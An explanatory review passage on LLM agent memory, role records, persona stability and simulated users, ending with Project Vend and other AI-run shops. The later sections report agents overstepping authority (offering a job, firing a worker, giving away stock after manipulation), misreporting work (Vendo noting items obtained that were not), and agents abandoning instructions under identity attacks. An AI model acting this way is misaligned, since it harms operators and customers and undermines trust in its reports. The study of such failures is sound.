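Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, arguing that the main obstacle is the "average persona", a model's tendency to give typical answers and leave out unusual ones. In one game where players chose a number, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the others much less often than people did.

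In a review of 21 studies, most compared their simulations with real data, but fewer than half explicitly checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found too little variation.

Whether a simulation needs realistic variation between people depends on the question. Wu and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods can divide even if everyone has the same mild preference, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds, where differences between people can decide the outcome. Suppose that 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have joined, and that their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If all 100 instead have the average threshold of about 50, nobody starts, so a simulation with the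 right average but too little variation would predict no protest.

Wu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report variation as well as averages and, when variation is too low, to claim only broad patterns in group behaviour. They also warn against testing a simulation on past events, because the model's training data may include the outcome.

This advice fits the evidence better than fully accepting or fully rejecting simulated people. A researcher could use simulated people to find confusing questions in a draft survey, or to suggest hypotheses to test on real people. Using simulated people to choose between two policies would require evidence that they respond to changes as real people do, and the results from economic games give little reason to assume this.

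## Architectures that keep role and memory outside the model

Most simulated people in survey research only have to answer questions. A simulated person who has to live through a whole day also needs a memory of its past and a plan, and a language model keeps neither from one call to the next. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) stored both outside the model, and many later agents share its basic design.

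*Generative Agents* describes 25 agents that lived in Smallville, a small town in a computer game, and all ran on GPT-3.5. Each agent started with a paragraph about itself. John Lin's paragraph, for example, describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy. The software split this paragraph into short statements and saved them as John's first memories. It then added what each agent saw, did and heard to that agent's *memory stream*, a list of notes in plain English. Each note records when the software created it and when the agent last used it.

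### Choosing which memories to read

The stream soon became too long for the context window, and a summary of it was too vague. When the researchers asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, an agent with a summary of all her experiences talked about events and cleanliness. An agent with a few well-chosen memories mentioned making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party. The software chooses memories by adding three numbers:

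score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours in the game since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation.

Before adding the numbers, the software rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The model then reads as many of the highest-scoring memories as fit. In the following invented example, a student with only three memories is talking to a classmate about a chemistry test. The arrows show the rescaling.

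| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate breakfast, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.2 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Heard that the test covers acids, 24 hours ago | 0.887 → 0.48 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.8 → 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Broke up with a partner, 48 hours ago | 0.786 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.3 → 0.17 | 1.17 |

The note about acids correctly ranks first. The break-up ranks second because it is important, although it has little to do with chemistry. None of the three numbers measures whether a memory is true, so a false memory can score as highly as a true one. Each use also makes a memory count as recent again, a weakness that SSGM's age filter shares.

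### Reflection and planning

Retrieving the right memories is not always enough. Researchers asked Klaus Mueller, an agent playing a student, which of his acquaintances he would like to spend an hour with. Using only his observations, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met more often than anyone else, but only in passing.

Park and colleagues therefore added *reflection*, in which the model draws general conclusions from its notes. As in MICROVERSE, reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events pass a threshold, here 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 notes and proposes three questions about them. The software retrieves notes relevant to each question, and the model writes conclusions and cites the notes that support them. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflection, he chose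 Maria, who is also absorbed in research.

These conclusions go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them, even when they are wrong. The citations let a person trace each conclusion to its sources.

Klaus also needed a plan. Given only his background and the time of day, the model sent him to lunch at noon, 12:30 and one o'clock. Each lunch was plausible when the model chose it, so this is a simple case of shallow plausibility. To prevent it, the model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. With a plan, Klaus had lunch at the café at noon, worked in the library at one and took a walk at three. The plan is also stored in the memory stream, and the agent can change it if something unexpected happens.

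### What 100 evaluators preferred

After two days of game time, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents about themselves and their memories, plans, reactions to events such as a burning breakfast, and views of other people. They also generated answers from agents that lacked parts of the architecture. For a human comparison, one crowdworker per agent watched a replay of its life and wrote answers in character.

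One hundred evaluators then ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings to ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

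If the researchers used TrueSkill's standard settings, an answer from the full architecture would beat one from an agent without reflection about 69 per cent of the time, and one from an agent with no memory stream about 93 per cent of the time. Every version answered from the memories the full architecture had collected, so the test probably understates the benefit of the missing parts.

The crowdworkers' answers were a modest standard. Park and colleagues wanted to know only whether the agents reached a basic level, and they had to replace four of the 25 sets. Believability also differs from accuracy. The evaluators could look up an agent's memories, but a confident answer with an invented detail may still seem more believable than an admission of ignorance.

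Some errors remained even with the full architecture. Rajiv, a painter, had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but he failed to retrieve that memory and said he had not followed the local election closely. Tom retrieved his plan to discuss the election at Isabella's party but not the memory of hearing about the party, so he did not know whether the party would take place.

Agents also embellished true memories. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the economist who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, which must have come from the model's training. Complete inventions were rare. The researchers found six hallucinations in 453 answers about whether one agent knew another.

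The agents were also too polite, which Park and colleagues suspect was a result of post-training. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely refused other agents' ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she eventually claimed an interest in literature.

The agents also did not always act on a stated interest. Seven of the 12 agents that Isabella invited to the party did not attend, and four of those seven said in interviews that they were interested but had made no plan to go.

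### A role record under a state machine

A single memory stream held both Isabella's character and everything other agents had told her, so their interests could gradually become hers. *Behavioral Continuity in Agentic LLMs* proposes an architecture called EMSA, which keeps the role in a separate record that people can audit. The record covers the agent's identity, constraints and goals, and how abstract its answers should be.

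A *deterministic state machine* governs this record. This program has a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so the same input in the same state always has the same result. For example, a booking agent might have the states "choosing a room", "awaiting payment" and "confirmed". If no rule leads directly from "choosing a room" to "confirmed", a persuasive customer cannot get a confirmed booking without paying, whatever the model writes.

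The researchers tested EMSA with five models from four providers on their own benchmark, the Drift Test Suite. It has five stress tests and six measures, such as whether an agent falls back on generic replies and whether it recovers its goal after an interruption. EMSA had the highest identity stability with every model. The effect was strongest when a user attacked the agent's identity directly, where EMSA raised the identity score by 0.096. All five ordinary agents abandoned their instructions under this attack, while all five EMSA agents kept to them.

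Giving the agents a longer context made their behaviour less stable in all five models. The researchers conclude that an agent needs control over its state more than extra information. ANCHOR also found no memory setting that reliably kept companions in their roles, which fits this conclusion. But five stress tests are few, and a developer would want to see the defence tested against many different attacks before relying on it. The state machine also protects only the record, and the model can still write a reply that contradicts the record unless something checks the reply.

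### Fixed traits and changing moods

A record of the role has to separate what should stay the same from what may change. If a customer insults a calm, introverted character ten times, giving the same polite reply each time would be unnatural, but so would suddenly shouting. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims for what it calls *Dynamic Persona Coherence*, in which the character's traits stay fixed while its mood responds to events. In the paper's example, the introvert becomes colder and withdraws.

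The record has three layers. Traits never change. Mood, on a scale from 0 to 10, changes quickly, and two slower numbers track the character's sense of purpose and its stress. After each event, GPT-4o estimates the effect on each number, between −2 and +2, taking the traits into account. For mood, S, the software then calculates

S(now) = S(before) + change

and keeps the result between 0 and 10. A promotion might raise mood from 6 to 8, and one public criticism might then lower it to 6.5.

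A model judge scores each reply. If the score is below 0.6, the software has the model rewrite the reply, using up to three earlier high-scoring replies as examples. In one test, the character Lisa Chen, an anxious and introverted journalist, wins a festival award. In the first draft, she networks all night at the party. In the corrected version, she is happy, worries about what she could have done better, and plans a quiet dinner with close friends.

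The overall score is the lower of two numbers:

score = min(traits, (mood + purpose and stress) / 2)

Getting the mood right therefore cannot make up for breaking character. The table shows averages for five characters, each played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Measure | Ordinary role prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mood | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Purpose and stress | 0.89 | 0.86 |
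| Overall | 0.725 | 0.920 |

Qi and colleagues report a gain of 26.8 per cent, an overall increase of 0.194 over the starting score. Nearly all of it comes from mood. Updating the numbers accounted for 85 per cent of the gain, and rewriting replies accounted for the rest.

The comparison put the ordinary prompt at a disadvantage. It fixed the character's mood at a neutral 5 and gave the model no memory of its earlier replies, so the model had little chance of following a build-up of stress. A stronger baseline would have included the conversation so far, as nearly every chat system does. GPT-4o also estimated the moods, judged the final replies and decided which replies to rewrite. The full system still won every comparison when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 judged the same replies, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own output does not explain the result, but no people rated the replies.

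The trait score may also encourage caricature. A reply gets 1 for a trait if it contains evidence of it, 0 if it contradicts it, and only 0.25 if the trait does not come up, even though a real introvert can discuss a train timetable without sounding introverted. The full system's perfect average means that the judge found evidence of every trait in every reply.

### When a role ought to change

An agent's views may need to change as well as its mood. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes an imagined simulation of how a new technology spreads over several decades, in which one agent, Stony, is a cautious traditionalist. If Stony adopts the technology after hearing a single enthusiastic story, it has lost its role. But if it still refuses once the technology is proven and all its friends use it, the role is too rigid for the simulation to show how people change their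 minds.

In their example, another agent tells Stony that the product worked well and that Stony saw it too, adding "Remember?" Stony has no such memory and should notice that. An architecture that blocks every change of opinion would keep Stony from accepting the false memory, but it would also keep Stony from responding to good evidence. Activation capping, which works inside the model, has the same problem because its floor stays in place whatever the agent learns.

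Traditional simulations handle this with an explicit rule. In the version of the Bass diffusion model that Zeng and colleagues use, each person can adopt a product because of advertising, with probability p, or because of friends, with a probability of q times the share s of friends who have adopted it. The chance of adopting it in a given year is

chance = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q × s)

With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, the person's chance of adopting the product is 1 per cent if no friends have adopted it, 8.4 per cent if half have, and 15.9 per cent if all have. The chance changes with the friends' behaviour while p and q stay fixed, so a researcher can see exactly why it changed.

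A state machine could apply the same rule to Stony, but Zeng and colleagues point out that everything would then depend on the number of friends, and the conversations would no longer matter. If the model sets Stony's attitude instead, the researcher has to work out from pages of dialogue why it changed. Zeng and colleagues ask that every change of attitude be traceable to something in the text, such as an earlier conversation or a reflection.

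Dynamic Persona Coherence does not solve this problem. It lets Stony become irritated or cheerful by changing mood and stress, but these don't include an opinion about technology. Even the character's current circumstances are in the fixed layer. Simulated citizens would need another layer that stored each belief with its evidence, so that the agent could revise the belief when the evidence changed.

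The objection is much weaker for agents that do a job. A hotel wants its booking agent to learn that a room is under repair, but not to reconsider whose interests it serves. Zeng and colleagues themselves recommend language-model agents mainly for uses like training and role play, where a stable role matters more than long-term change.

### Following what really happened

A simulated user can stay in role and still refer to events that never happened. It might ask an agent to send a report that the agent failed to create. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ISE*, call this *state hallucination* and try to prevent it by having the agent run real commands on an isolated computer. They use the resulting conversations to train other agents.

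Under its instructions, the simulated user must stay in the position of the person who wants something done, write in a style that suits its background, ask for one step at a time, and respond to what has happened so far. Before it writes, it reads the conversation, including the agent's latest reply, which the agent writes after its commands have run.

In one conversation, the user was Mei Lin, a product manager at an education company. The agent tried to fetch code from GitHub, but the command failed. It then tried an access token, which GitHub rejected with error 401 (invalid login details). Mei Lin gave up on GitHub and asked the agent to continue with local files. The agent wrote a program to analyse the team's work, ran it, and scheduled it to run regularly.

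Luo and colleagues searched 202,997 user messages for 23 phrases typical of an assistant, such as "I'd be happy to". These phrases appeared in 40 messages, or 0.02 per cent. The real rate of role drift is probably higher, because an agent can take over its partner's role without using any of them. The researchers also kept only conversations in which the user declared the task complete, about 46 per cent of the number they set out to create. If users who lost their role were less likely to finish, the search would have missed them.

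Training on the conversations raised the success rate of Qwen3 8B on 114 computer tasks from 19.3 to 37.7 per cent. Training on conversations cut off after the user's first message raised it to only 28.1 per cent. Longer conversations evidently helped, but this test does not show how much of the gain came from the role instructions or from the real commands.

The simulated user's grounding is also weak because it learns about the computer through the agent's reply, so an agent that wrongly reported success could mislead it. Giving the user the error messages and the list of new files directly would fix this.

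### The second phase of Project Vend

Anthropic's shop put several of these ideas to work with real customers. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models took over as Claudius, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better tools:

- A customer database kept track of customers, orders and deliveries.
- The inventory always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
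- A web browser let it compare suppliers, prices and delivery times.
- It could create payment links and so collect the money before ordering.
- It could set reminders for itself and collect feedback through forms.

These tools stored facts that Claudius had previously got wrong in records maintained by software. An agent that can see the cost of a tungsten cube is less likely to sell it at a loss by mistake, and an agent with payment links does not need to remember an account number. A person still had to approve every purchase.

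One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had named a low price and an early date without checking. Customers now got higher prices and longer waits, but the promises were realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory that keeps staff from repeating old mistakes.

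Anthropic also added two agents. One of them, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls, and many of its products made a profit. Anthropic credits part of this success to a clear division of work, because Claudius could then concentrate on food and drink.

The other new agent, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. The two agents sometimes talked all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much like the paired copies of Claude Opus 4. The shop did begin to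 make money, but Anthropic suspects that this happened despite Seymour's management.

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so Seymour's approval added little protection. More forceful prompts later stopped most of the nightly conversations and reduced unwise discounts.

The business improved. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts over the same period, and staff grew tired of asking for discounts.

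The agents remained easy to manipulate. Both were ready to sign a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered someone a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius accepted an unproven claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that an employee, Mihir, was now the chief executive.

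Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of whole shops and cafés, with a lead agent supervising others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson now doubts that people could run the vending machine much better. The agents running these larger businesses still have memory failures. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that a café agent in Stockholm ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs suspects that the agent's earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. In San Francisco, a shop agent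 called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's policy but had forgotten it and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

### One turn of a booking agent

A developer can combine these methods so that the agent reads its record every time and cannot change it without a check. Suppose that a hotel's booking agent has this invented record:

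- Role: sells rooms for the hotel; may not waive fees
- Booking: Ms Silva, Room 103, 12 to 14 May, $300, no late check-out
- Earlier stays: none
- Stage: confirmed

Ms Silva writes to ask for the $20 late check-out that she saw on the hotel's website. The agent's turn has four steps:

1. It reads. The software loads the record and looks up late check-out in the hotel's database, which lists it as available for $20. The model receives both.
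2. It drafts. As with the structured responses that reduced echoing, the model fills in separate fields, here a reply and a proposed change to the booking. The reply thanks Ms Silva for coming back after her stay in March and offers the late check-out for free. The proposed change sets the fee to $0.
3. It checks. A program finds that the fee does not match the database and that the role forbids waiving it. A model judge compares the reply with the record and finds no stay in March. The software sends these objections to the model, which writes a new draft without the earlier stay and with a fee of $20. This draft passes.
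4. It commits. The software saves the late check-out in the database and waits for confirmation. It then updates the total to $320 and sends the reply.

Because of the order of the last step, if the database rejects the change, Ms Silva does not get a message saying that the hotel has made it.

*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) describes a similar method for programming, in which each draft and its check form a single step. A program called a guard function decides whether to accept the draft. On three coding tasks, the method raised the success rate of small models that could follow instructions by up to 66 percentage points, while using 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computing. A booking agent might gain less, because a program can test code by running it but cannot test whether a reply is polite that way.

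The table shows what the checks would do with different errors by the booking agent.

| Error | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waived fee | Yes | A program can compare two numbers |
| Invented earlier stay | Usually | The judge has the record but may overlook a claim |
| Confirmation of a change that failed | Yes | The reply waits for the database |
| Reply written as if by the guest | Usually | The judge can compare it with the role |
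| Gradual change in tone | Rarely | Each reply may pass on its own |
| Foolish deal that no rule forbids | No | There is nothing to compare it with |
| Guest's request missing from the record | No | The draft agrees with an incomplete record |
| False entry in the record | No | The draft agrees with the false entry |

A false entry can make the check reject a correct reply. If a model misread an earlier message and recorded Ms Silva's departure as 13 May, the check would pass a reply with that date and fail one with the correct date. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain a new error and another 3 per cent repeat a false entry. A check that catches nine out of ten new errors would reduce the first figure to 1 per cent but leave the second unchanged.

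This happened to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference held by *Fortune* magazine. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as official. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how Vendo, under dozens of simultaneous requests, noted that it had obtained items when it had not, then ordered everything the night before the event. A report that the items were ready would have passed a check against Vendo's own notes.

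The best protection is to control where entries come from. The software could mark an item as bought only when it receives an order number from the supplier, whatever the model writes. An entry based on conversation, such as Ms Silva's departure date, could link to the original message, as in SSGM's permanent log. The agent could also ask her to confirm the date before changing anything that depends on it.

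Keeping the role in a record should also make it easier to replace the model without changing the agent. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test of this. The developer runs the agent several times with the old model to see how much its behaviour varies by chance, then runs it with the new model and the same record. The agent passes only if every behaviour the developer measures stays within the old range. For example, if the old model waives between two and five of every 100 fees and the new one waives 12, the record has not preserved the role. The test includes both questions about the agent's policy and tasks that require applying it, because the two can give different results.
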